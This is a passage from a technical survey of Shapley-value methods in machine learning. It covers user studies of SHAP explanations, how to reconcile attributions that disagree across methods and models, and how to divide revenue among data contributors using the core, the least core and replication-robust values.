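None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline versions made people substantially more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. More confidence without more accuracy is a good reason to worry about this, though the odds ratios don't directly show that explanations led people to accept more of the model's mistakes.

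The audit found no evidence of a gain in accuracy, but it can't rule out a useful one as firmly as the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues could for its own task. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, the joint-marginal version's odds ratio of 1.19 would raise this to about 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77% to 87%.

Researchers often judge explanations by automatic scores instead of asking people, but the audit gives good reason to doubt that practice. None of the automatic scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. The filtered version concentrated the credit on a few features more than any other version, which is commonly thought to make an explanation easier to understand, but people found it confusing. The zero baseline had the worst clarity rating, even though it did best on a test that removes the most important features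 and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the audit's credits within milliseconds. The top feature in these estimates matched that of a slower reference calculation 90% of the time with the zero baseline, 63% with the conditional version and 53% with the counterfactual one. The last two versions raised people's confidence most, so some of that confidence may have come from estimates that didn't match the definitions.

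### What user studies can say about axioms

All eight versions in the audit use the Shapley weights, so each satisfies the four axioms for its own game, apart from estimation errors. Differences between them are evidence about how to fill in absent features, but not about whether efficiency or symmetry is a good requirement, because the audit included no measure that does without them.

The participants could hardly have noticed whether the attributions satisfied the axioms. The chart showed only four of the fraud data's 54 features, so nobody could check that the credits added up to the gap in the score. The chart also omitted null players, and additivity would have mattered only to someone combining two models. Adding a total for the other 50 features to the chart might affect people's understanding more than switching to the Banzhaf value would.

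The comparison by Kaur and colleagues has a similar problem. People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. But the two groups saw different charts explaining different models. The result can help someone choose between the two tools as they are, but a theorist can't use it to determine which part of the SHAP tool caused the difficulty.

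The task matters too, because judging whether an alert is correct requires knowledge about the world, which even a perfect attribution of the model's score doesn't contain. The attribution can help only if the participant knows enough to spot bad reasoning. One group in the study by Weerts and colleagues did this when it noticed that a capital gain had lowered someone's predicted income, which seemed backwards. If SHAP values don't improve such judgments, that is a reason not to show them to people for this purpose, but they could still describe the model accurately.

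User studies bear more directly on the reasons people give for the axioms. For features, those reasons concern what readers need, and in particular the claim that credits with a fixed total are easy to understand. If only one data scientist in eighteen can say what the numbers represent, that claim needs evidence beyond its plausibility. The finding doesn't refute the efficiency axiom, since a better chart might fix the problem, but anyone who defends the axiom on these grounds should be able to produce such a chart.

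A direct test would keep the model, the game and the chart fixed and change only the weights, for example by showing one group Shapley values and another leave-one-out values. Participants would answer the contrastive question about some cases and predict the effect of a specific change in others. A third group could see the results of direct queries instead. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this third group to predict more accurately, but it doesn't show which weights would help people most with the contrastive question.

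## Combining attributions that disagree

An analyst can usually compute several attributions for one decision by changing the method or by training another equally accurate model. These attributions often rank the features differently.

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks by Krishna and co-authors. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Much of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient describes small changes at the input, while KernelSHAP compares the input with a whole population, so the two need not match. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features, fill in absent features in the same way and have enough samples. If two exact methods pass these checks and satisfy the four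 axioms, they must agree by the uniqueness theorem. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and handle interactions. It adds that correlation between features can be enough to cause disagreement, even about a feature with a purely linear effect.

Disagreement between models is harder to explain away, because it remains when the method is fixed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons, on 24 data sets, between models that gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. For example, boosted trees and a logistic regression both rated one defendant high-risk, but SHAP gave the most credit to prior convictions for the trees and to age for the regression. Models of the same type agreed with each other much more than trees agreed with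 linear models, which Thackshanaramana attributes to interactions that a linear model can't represent. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in the models' scores, since two models can both refuse an applicant with very different scores.

### Why correlated features change places

Suppose income and savings, measured in standard deviations from their averages, are almost perfectly correlated. One model scores applicants by 3 × income + savings, and a second by income + 3 × savings. The two models give every applicant nearly the same score. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, the marginal game attributes 3 to income and 1 to savings in the first model, and 1 to income and 3 to savings in the second.

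Chance can decide which of these models a bank ends up with. In boosted trees, each tree corrects the errors that earlier trees left. If the first tree happens to split on income, it removes much of what savings could have explained, so later trees use savings less. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, in an idealized case where two features have correlation $\rho$, the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. This ratio is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but it was only 2 in their simulation of trees with a single split. The lasso tends to keep only one feature of a correlated group. Random forests train their trees independently, so the importances even out.

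Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. In 52 data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features switched order in more than a tenth of the models. One such pair was enough for a data set to count, so those with many features qualified more easily. The share was 93% for data sets with at least 20 features and 35% for the rest.

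Correlated features change places in the ranking only if they matter about equally. In a breast-cancer data set, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between models. In a set of consumer loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed places, because age mattered about three times as much. Some of the instability in the breast-cancer data came from using different test cases for each model. When every model used the same test cases, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

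### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features can't have three properties at once when good models disagree. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across the data.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ is more important in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking whichever model we explain.
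- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness as another name for efficiency.)

The proof needs only two models, one in which income is more important than savings and one in which savings is more important. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put savings first, which is a contradiction.

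Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, though a reader can also check it by hand. They acknowledge that the proof is simple, and see their contribution as identifying the right assumption and working out which combinations of the three properties are possible when it holds. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When features are correlated, this set will often contain models that rank two features in opposite orders.

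Not everyone needs all three properties. Someone debugging a particular model can give up stability, because the other models are irrelevant to the bug. A scientist using the breast-cancer data to learn about the disease needs stability, because a ranking that depends on the random seed isn't a finding about tumours.

### Averaging over many models

For the scientist, Caraker and colleagues recommend a method called DASH. It trains $M$ models independently and averages each feature's importance across them:

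$$\bar\phi_j=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_j(f_m).$$

Here $\phi_j(f_m)$ is the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ in model $f_m$. If income and savings are interchangeable and each dominates in half the models, their averages are equal and DASH ranks them as tied. DASH satisfies stability but not completeness. It also discards each model's ranking of features within a correlated group, which is the part of the ranking most likely to change with retraining.

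The averages will almost never be exactly equal. If two features are truly interchangeable, the difference between their averages is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many models we train. The analyst therefore has to declare a tie when the difference is small compared with its variation across models, and Caraker and colleagues give a statistical test for this. The test can't distinguish a true tie from a small difference that needs more models to detect.

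They estimate that keeping the risk of a wrong order to 5% requires averaging about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, across models, of the difference in importance. For the two tumour measurements, this is about 120 models. Averaging ten models left the rate of reversals at 45%, no better than a single model, and averaging 25 reduced it to 30%. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals from 16–19% to under 4%.

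### Models as voters

One can also combine the rankings and ignore the scores, treating each model or method as a voter. Three voting rules are common.

Borda's rule gives a feature one point for each feature a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points across voters. A Condorcet winner is a feature that beats every other feature in a pairwise majority vote, and a Condorcet rule ranks such a feature first whenever one exists. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counted over all voters, where a disagreement is a pair of features that a voter orders the other way. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) notes that Kemeny's rule is a Condorcet rule.

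Suppose three models rank income first, debt second and age third, and two rank debt first, age second and income third. Income beats each of the other features by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and Kemeny's rule returns the ranking shared by the first three models. Borda's rule gives debt 7 points, income 6 and age 2, which is an order that none of the five models produced.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In the next example, three models each put an applicant 12 points above the average score, but they divide the 12 points differently:

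| Model | Income | Debt | Age | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Income, debt, age |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Debt, age, income |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Age, income, debt |
| Average | 5 | 3.67 | 3.33 | Income, debt, age |

Two models rank income above debt, two rank debt above age, and two rank age above income, so the majorities form a cycle. Borda's rule gives every feature 3 points. Under Kemeny's rule, each model's ranking has four pairwise disagreements in total and the other three possible rankings have five, so the models' rankings tie. Averaging the credits does give an order, because it takes into account the large lead model 1 gives income.

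Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute, since twenty features have more than two quintillion possible rankings. *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses Borda's rule as an approximation. The Borda ranking's total disagreement is at most five times the minimum, and it is close to Kemeny's ranking if every voter reports one true ranking with random errors. That assumption is reasonable for repeated noisy estimates of one model's SHAP values, but not for models that use interchangeable features differently, because there is no single true ranking of those features.

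### Arrow's theorem without people

Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to these rules. It concerns any rule that takes a ranking from each of a finite number of voters, at least two, and combines them into a collective result for at least three options. The rankings may contain ties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

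- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference the result must follow.

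Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, proves a version of the theorem in which the voters are kinds of evidence, such as animal experiments and clinical experience, and the options are hypotheses about how influenza spreads. *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020) describes a related proposal by Samir Okasha, in which the voters are the virtues of scientific theories. So the mathematics doesn't require voters with interests, but the reasons for accepting the conditions may, and those reasons have to be reconsidered for models.

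Weak Pareto still makes sense, because a summary shouldn't rank age above income when every model does the opposite. Unrestricted domain is reasonable too, at least for correlated features. If three features are exactly interchangeable, all six orders are equally likely in each model, and the majority rankings of three independently trained models will form a cycle about 5.6% of the time.

There is less reason to require a full ranking here than in an election, where somebody has to win, because an analyst can leave two features unranked. There is also much less reason to require non-dictatorship, because ignoring a model doesn't wrong it. If the bank makes its decisions with model 2, the explanation of those decisions should use only model 2's ranking.

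Borda's rule violates independence. In the example with five models, deleting age puts income ahead of debt by three points to two. An analyst could therefore change the order of two features by adding an irrelevant third. One defence of the rule is that the gap between debt and income is probably larger in a model that ranks age between them, but this is a crude way to estimate the gap when the credits themselves are available.

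Arrow excluded such information for people because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Stegenga accepts that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if the inputs are absolute degrees of support, but argues that much of science can supply only rankings. Attributions are numerical, and efficiency puts the three models' credits on a common scale, since each model divides the same 12 points. The axiom is therefore useful here even though nobody is being paid. The credits no longer share a scale if one model outputs probabilities and another log-odds, or if one method reports SHAP values and another gradients. Voting on ranks is then easier to justify, though the methods may still be measuring different things.

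Caraker and colleagues tried to derive their theorem and Arrow's from a common result but found no nontrivial one. The aggregation rule in Arrow's theorem can use all the rankings to reach a compromise, but a ranking that must be faithful to every model cannot compromise between models that disagree.

### Tests of voting on feature rankings

*Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation* (2023) combined feature rankings from four models that help a computer-algebra program choose the order of its variables. It rejected Borda's rule because a low rank from one model can push a feature far down the combined ranking. With ten features, one that comes first in three models and last in the fourth gets 27 Borda points, while one that comes second in all four gets 32. The paper instead used the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Under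 this rule, the same two features get 3.1 and 2 points. The combined ranking put second a feature that no earlier work had considered relevant. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), which covers selecting disease markers from gene activity, describes other options, such as using a feature's median or best position across the rankings.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combined the rankings from SHAP, LIME and Anchor, a method that finds conditions under which a prediction rarely changes. They gave more weight to methods that scored well on three measures. Complexity is meant to capture how simple an explanation is. Stability is how little the ranking changes when they add noise to the data. Faithfulness is how well the ranking matches the change in the prediction when they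 reset each feature to a baseline value. They then ranked the combination and its three components from 1 (best) to 4 on each measure. These are the averages over five data sets, with five cases from each:

| Method | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined by weighted sum | 1.48 | 2.65 | 2.32 |
| SHAP alone, same test | 3.42 | 1.08 | 2.20 |
| Combined by Condorcet rule | 3.96 | 2.64 | 2.44 |
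| SHAP alone, same test | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.48 |

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum is the better rule, but nearly all of its advantage is in complexity. Their formula for complexity uses only the ranks, so every ranking without ties gets the same score, whichever features it puts first, and the measure reflects only how a method handles ties. The two rules were almost equal on stability and faithfulness, and SHAP alone was much more stable than either combination. The test also doesn't compare scores with votes, because the weighted sum replaces each feature's score with one over the square of its rank.

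### What a compromise describes

An advantage of averaging signed credits over voting is that the result describes a model one could use. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the average of several models' Shapley values equals the Shapley values of the model that averages their outputs. In the example with income and savings, the average credits are 2 and 2, which are the credits in the model 2 × income + 2 × savings.

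Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had identical roles. The networks' typical errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, and the averaged network's was 0.42, so the averaged attributions described a more accurate model than any of the five. They still gave $x_2$ a credit of 4.65 and $x_1$ only 3.90 for an input where the two should have been equal. Averaging the ranks also put $x_2$ first, because four of the five networks ranked it first. The remaining network had the second-lowest error, so its different ranking was no sign that it was wrong.

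Averages of absolute values, as in DASH, don't describe the averaged model. If a feature adds 5 points in one model and subtracts 5 in another, its average absolute credit is 5, but its credit in the averaged model is 0. Signed averages, however, can violate weak Pareto if we rank features by the size of their credits. The signed average ranks this feature below one that adds 1 point in both models, even though the first feature ranks higher in each model.

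Laberge and colleagues prefer to report only statements that hold for every sufficiently accurate model. For the five networks, they would report that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each matter more than a third feature, but would not rank $x_1$ against $x_2$. In Arrow's terms, they keep weak Pareto and give up the full ranking. They also tried this on house prices, allowing models whose error was up to 200 dollars above the minimum. For the cheapest house, poor quality and a small ground floor were among the main reasons for the low price in every model. Having no garage lowered the price in only some of the models, so the explanation left the garage out. However, one unusual model is enough to exclude a statement, and a looser limit on the error lets in more such models. Laberge and colleagues point out that rules for combining attributions, unlike rules for combining predictions, can't be tested against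 a correct answer.

When a lender refuses a loan, there is at least a specific model to explain. Caraker and colleagues simulated 6,602 refusals with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, and for 43% of the applicants the main reason depended on which model the lender used. They propose giving applicants the reason produced by DASH, which is the same for any lender that averages those 25 models. But if the model that refused an applicant relied on her bonus, it would be wrong to tell her that the reason was her salary, even if most of the other 24 models would have refused her because of her salary.

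## Dividing money among data contributors

A firm whose records helped train a model may want a share of the revenue, rather than the explanation a refused loan applicant wants. Dividing money is the use of attribution closest to the problem the axioms were made for, because there are real claimants and a real sum. Diehl and Wilson note that researchers have proposed using the Shapley value and related measures to divide royalties for generated content and revenue from health data.

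*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes how such a sum could arise. Shops sell counts of passers-by to logistics companies that want to forecast demand. A company can't know in advance which shops' data will help, so it bids for accuracy, offering perhaps $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement. The marketplace trains a model on the shops' data, charges the company according to the improvement, and divides the money among the shops.

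A coalition's worth is now an amount of money, and the buyer decides what accuracy is worth, which removes some of the freedom a biased valuator could exploit. Someone still has to decide what model the data from two shops alone would have produced. Agarwal and colleagues also leave out the cost of collecting data, privacy concerns, and the premium a buyer might pay for exclusive access.

### The Shapley value and the core

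Suppose A's data are useful only in combination with B's or C's, and A earns 12 with either or both of them. This example has the same structure as the fraud model with a duplicated warning sign, so the Shapley value again gives 8 to A and 2 each to B and C. A and B together then get 10, although they could earn 12 without C.

The core rules this out because it contains only divisions that give every coalition at least what it could earn on its own. A and B must together get at least 12 of the 12, which leaves nothing for C. A and C must also get at least 12, which leaves nothing for B. The only division in the core therefore gives all 12 to A.

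Competition would lead to the same result. If A offered B 2, C could offer to take 1, and B and C would undercut each other until the price reached zero. If C were not in the market, A and B would both be essential. The Shapley value would give them 6 each, and the core would contain every split of the 12 that gives neither a negative amount. C's arrival costs B 4 under the Shapley value and up to 12 under the core.

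B can object that collecting her data cost money, which the core doesn't account for because it assumes the data already exists. If B and C both expect to be paid nothing, both might decide against collecting data, and A's data would then be worthless.

In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) argue for the core because payments should discourage any group of suppliers from withdrawing, and the Shapley value doesn't ensure this. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) similarly interprets payments in the core as the prices a buyer must pay to keep the data available.

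The core usually contains many divisions or none, so Yan and Procaccia choose one using the egalitarian least core, one of the nonlinear measures that Li and colleagues tested for ranking. When the core isn't empty, this is its most equal division. Yan and Procaccia see little loss in giving up linearity, since one can define the game on the whole test set instead of adding up credits for separate test cases.

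Their reply works for test cases but not for separate sales. Suppose one buyer would pay 12 for A's and B's data together and nothing for either alone. A second buyer would pay 8 for A's data, with or without B's. If the marketplace divides the two payments separately, the most equal core divisions give A and B 6 each from the first sale and give A all 8 from the second, for totals of 14 and 6. If it divides the combined 20, the core guarantees A only 8, so the most equal core division is 10 each. A gets 4 less because the marketplace combined the sales. The Shapley value gives A 14 and B 6 either way.

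Yan and Procaccia also argue that people see the core as fair. They cite a 1988 paper by Williams as evidence that the core predicts how people divide money in market settings, with weaker support for the Shapley value. But B might accept a share of zero because C is ready to undercut her, and still consider the result unfair. A better test would be to ask outsiders with no money at stake, as Dubey did. They favoured splits that lead to the Shapley value. But he asked them about facilities they could picture, and dividing the 12 among A, B and C by his method requires a facility worth −12, which is harder to picture.

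### When the core is empty

Suppose any two of three data owners can supply everything a buyer needs, so each pair is worth 12 and so are all three together. A division of the money is in the core only if every pair gets at least 12. The three pairs' payments must then add up to at least 36, which counts each owner twice, so the owners must receive at least 18 in total. No division is in the core because there is only 12 to divide.

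The least core minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition. In this case it contains only the division 4, 4 and 4, which leaves each pair 4 short of what it could earn.

Overlapping data often make the core empty. If A and B hold identical data worth 12, each could earn 12 alone, so the core would require payments of 24 when only 12 is available. More generally, the core is empty whenever the owners' datasets, valued separately, add up to more than the combined data are worth. Under diminishing returns, which Yan and Procaccia themselves say are typical when models learn from labelled data, this happens whenever overlap reduces the total. In such markets, the main argument for the core, that nobody has a reason to leave, doesn't apply, and the least core can only limit how much any group loses by staying.

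The least core can also contain very different divisions. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, give an example with six players, whom we can take to be data owners. Four useful owners add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any group, and two others add 5 each. A group earns a further 60 if it includes all four useful owners and neither of the others. All six together earn 50, while the four useful owners alone earn 100.

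| Owner | Shapley | Least core, solver's choice | Least core, most equal | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.50 | 13.50 |
| Adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.50 | 15.50 |
| Adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.50 | 19.50 |
| Adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.50 | 21.50 |
| First harmful owner | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Second harmful owner | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

The last three columns all belong to the least core. In each, the useful owners together get 70, 30 less than they could earn on their own. The first of these columns is the division the software returned. The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In this game it pays each useful owner what they add plus 7.50, whereas the most equal division pays them all the same. An owner who adds 14 could therefore receive 17.50, 21.50 or 44 under divisions that all minimize the worst shortfall.

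The Shapley value pays the two harmful owners 3 each because they help most coalitions. A marketplace would do better to turn them away and earn 100. The negative payments in the least core reveal this problem and so are useful for diagnosis, although nobody would join a market to pay 10.

Computing the least core exactly requires the worth of every coalition. Yan and Procaccia prove that a random sample is enough to keep the shortfall within the minimum for, say, 99% of coalitions, and that the sample size needed grows only in proportion to the number of owners. This guarantee is weak because it could hold even if every small group were underpaid. With 20 owners, groups of four or fewer make up only about 0.6% of the million possible coalitions, yet small groups may find it easiest to organize a withdrawal. The theorem allows any sampling distribution, so one can draw small groups more often,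 but then the guarantee covers large groups less well. Yan and Procaccia also prove that approximating the nucleolus can take exponentially many coalitions.

Experiments with individual training examples give little reason to prefer either standard for payment. Yan and Procaccia found that the least core identified important examples somewhat better than Shapley estimates did when both used the same limited number of trained models. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* reports mixed results across data sets. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the original experiments and found that the two performed broadly similarly, though the least core was better at finding the most valuable examples. They doubt that such values can support payments at all, because most lie close to zero and rerunning the valuation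 can reorder many examples. This is less of a problem with a few large suppliers than with thousands of individuals.

### Entering the market twice

Data cost almost nothing to copy, so a seller can open a second account and offer the same records again. Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 12. The Shapley value gives them 6 each. If B enters twice, each of the three identical players gets 4, so B collects 8 and A gets 4. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to argue that when goods are free to copy, fairness also requires that adding copies not raise a seller's total payment by more than a small tolerance.

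They present the condition as an addition to Shapley's axioms, but the example shows that it conflicts with two of them. Symmetry requires equal payments to the three entries, and efficiency requires the payments to total 12, so any rule that satisfies both pays B 8. The least core also pays B 8, so switching to it doesn't help.

Copying data can also lower a contributor's total payment. If the buyer needs both A's and B's data, each gets 6. If B enters the same data again under a second account, A's data needs to be combined with only one of B's two copies. A then gets 8 and B's accounts get 2 each, so B's total falls from 6 to 4. For the same reason, two competing suppliers of the same essential data can raise their joint payment from 4 to 6 by merging.

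*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that diminishing returns separate the two cases. If every owner adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it, and copies add nothing to a group that already has the original, copying never lowers an owner's total Shapley value. The total rises towards what the owner could earn alone, and the first copy brings the largest gain. In the example with identical data, B's total rises from 6 to 8 with one copy and 9 with two, and approaches 12 as B adds more.

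A copy adds nothing once another copy has arrived, so B is paid only for her first entry to arrive. The more entries she has, the earlier the first one tends to arrive, and with diminishing returns, earlier data adds more. The remedy is to give less weight to small coalitions. The Banzhaf value does this, and Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the Shapley weights on small coalitions. The table shows the payment to A, then the total for all of B's entries, when their identical data are worth 12.

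| Measure | B enters once | B enters twice | B enters three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 3 and 9 |
| Banzhaf | 6 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 1.50 and 4.50 |
| Robust Shapley | 6 and 6 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |

The Banzhaf value and the Robust Shapley value both keep symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom but give up efficiency. When B enters twice, the Banzhaf value leaves 3 of the 12 unpaid and the Robust Shapley value leaves 6. Scaling the payments up to total 12 would again give B 8 and the other contributor 4, so B would still gain by copying.

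Under the Robust Shapley value, B no longer gains by copying, but A still loses, so a supplier could use copies to hurt a rival. Three honest firms that happened to hold the same data would get only 2 each, because the rule treats them like one firm with three accounts. If the marketplace keeps the unpaid money, it profits from duplicates and has little reason to look for them.

Payments based on the Banzhaf value can also exceed the revenue available. In the game where A needs either B or C, the Banzhaf values are 9 for A and 3 each for B and C, so the marketplace would owe 15 out of revenue of 12. Han and colleagues show that payments based on the Robust Shapley value never exceed total revenue when returns diminish.

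A supplier might alter the copies slightly to avoid detection. Han and colleagues prove that the supplier gains little by doing this if the altered copies are still nearly redundant. If each one adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of a group that already contains another, $k$ altered copies and the altered original together earn at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than exact copies would.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps the Shapley weights but changes the game by redefining the worth of each group of contributors. In its test, one party held images of the digits 0 and 8, and another held images of 2 and 8. The second party also entered up to four extra copies of its data. When accuracy defined the worths, the copying party's total Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. With the redefined worths, the two parties received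 equal amounts. The Shapley axioms now apply to the new game, so efficiency no longer guarantees that the payments add up to the value of the model's accuracy.

### Paying in the order of production

A marketplace can instead give up symmetry between originals and copies if its operators know which data came first. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose Asymmetric Data Shapley for models that several firms build in stages. One firm might supply raw data, another generate extra examples from them, and a third remove duplicates. Like the asymmetric values for features, the measure averages only over orders in which earlier stages come first. Each stage therefore receives what it adds to the stages before it, and its members divide that amount by the ordinary Shapley value.

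Once the stages are fixed, four axioms determine the payments. Efficiency and linearity take their usual form, and symmetry applies only within a stage. The null-player axiom is stricter than usual because it gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing once all earlier stages are in place, even if their data would have been valuable on its own. If a second firm sells exact copies of raw data at a later stage, it earns nothing for them and the original suppliers lose nothing. Zheng and colleagues point out that paying for the copies could take money from copyright holders whose work was duplicated.

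Asymmetric Data Shapley also avoids some awkward hypotheticals. Suppose a data set earns 10, and a firm that checks its labels raises this to 14. Calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for what the checking would be worth with no labels to check. If that figure is zero, the data supplier gets 12 and the checker gets 2. Asymmetric Data Shapley doesn't use this figure, and pays the supplier 10 and the checker 4.

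As with features, however, contributing first is a disadvantage when the result also depends on a later contributor. Suppose a hospital supplies raw medical images that earn nothing until a firm labels them, and 12 afterwards. Asymmetric Data Shapley pays the firm 12 and the hospital nothing. The ordinary Shapley value pays them 6 each, which seems better because neither can earn anything without the other.

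Suppliers of identical data can also be paid differently depending on when the buyer uses it. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two firms supply identical data for successive rounds of training, and the model improves by 5 in the first round and 1 in the second. Under their measure, the firms receive 5 and 1. If the second round would also have improved an untrained model by 5, each firm receives 3 under the Shapley value. The second firm could reasonably question being paid less because of the buyer's schedule.

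When the order is uncertain, Zheng and colleagues suggest averaging over the plausible orders or reporting the range of payments. If two firms have identical data worth 12, each firm's payment can range from 0 to 12. If both orders are equally likely, each firm's average payment is 6, which is its Shapley value. A supplier can also get around the rule by passing off a copy as original raw data, because the copy is then included in the first stage, where the money is divided symmetrically. The rule therefore protects against copying only to the extent that the records of where the data came from are accurate.

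Zheng and colleagues compared the ordinary Shapley value with Asymmetric Data Shapley in 100 simulated markets built from images of handwritten digits. Two suppliers provided raw data, a service removed duplicates, and a fourth participant sold an exact copy of the cleaned data. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copy about 0.14 of the total gain of 0.38 in accuracy, cut the raw suppliers' payment by about a third, and left the service with almost nothing. Asymmetric Data Shapley gave the copy zero, as its definition requires. The experiment shows how much the choice of measure changes the payments, but not which division is fairer.

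In another experiment, language models trained on data sets selected by Asymmetric Data Shapley did better than models trained on those selected by leave-one-out. This result doesn't support the asymmetry, because the three data sets available in each round belonged to the same stage, so the measure was just the Shapley value computed from the model's current state.

### Paying for data that nobody may see

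Hospitals that can't share patient records can still train a model together through federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own data and sends only an update to the model. An update can still reveal something about patients, so secure aggregation hides the individual updates and shows the server only their sum. The server then can't compute the worth of most coalitions of hospitals, which it needs to calculate the Shapley value.

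In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) propose the Fair-Private score for dividing payment under secure aggregation. Each hospital knows its own update, so it can test the starting model with only that update added and the final model with only that update removed. The score averages these two marginal contributions, and the hospitals' scores are then rescaled to add up to the total. This method satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but the rescaling violates linearity. They say that no score can be both linear and efficient using only the models available under secure aggregation.

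Fair-Private relies on each hospital to report its own contribution, so a hospital that wants more money can exaggerate. The other score, Everybody-Else, therefore calculates a hospital's payment only from what the others report. Each of them reports how well the group does without its own update, and how much the rest of the group adds to that update. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, hospitals A, B and C contribute 0, 1 and 2, and a group's value is the sum of its members' contributions. Fair-Private pays exactly these amounts, as the Shapley value does. Everybody-Else pays 0.75, 1 and 1.25, which violates the null-player axiom because A is paid despite contributing nothing.

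They call this a small price, since a hospital that wants to free-ride can send random noise instead of an update that is obviously empty. But the price grows with the number of participants. When contributions simply add up to a total $V$ among $n$ hospitals, and hospital $i$ contributes $c_i$, the formula for Everybody-Else reduces to

$$\frac{V}{n}+\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\left(c_i-\frac{V}{n}\right).$$

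This is an equal share plus a small correction. If one of nine hospitals contributes everything, it gets 12.5% of the money and each of the other eight gets 10.9%.

The published tests could easily miss this. With nine participants and four image datasets, both new scores had average rank correlations of about 0.89 to 0.95 with an approximate Shapley value, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the payments are. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores, after subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the average, which removes the shrinkage when contributions simply add up.

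Everybody-Else is also easier to manipulate than its design suggests. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can lower the others' scores by under-reporting, and suggest using medians or checks for unusual reports. Because the scores are rescaled to a fixed total, lowering the others' scores raises the participant's own payment. In the example with three hospitals, A should report 3 for each of its two measurements. If it reports 0 for both, its payment rises from 0.75 to 1.50, which is half the money, even though it contributed nothing. The other two hospitals' payments fall from 1 and 1.25 to 0.50 and 1.
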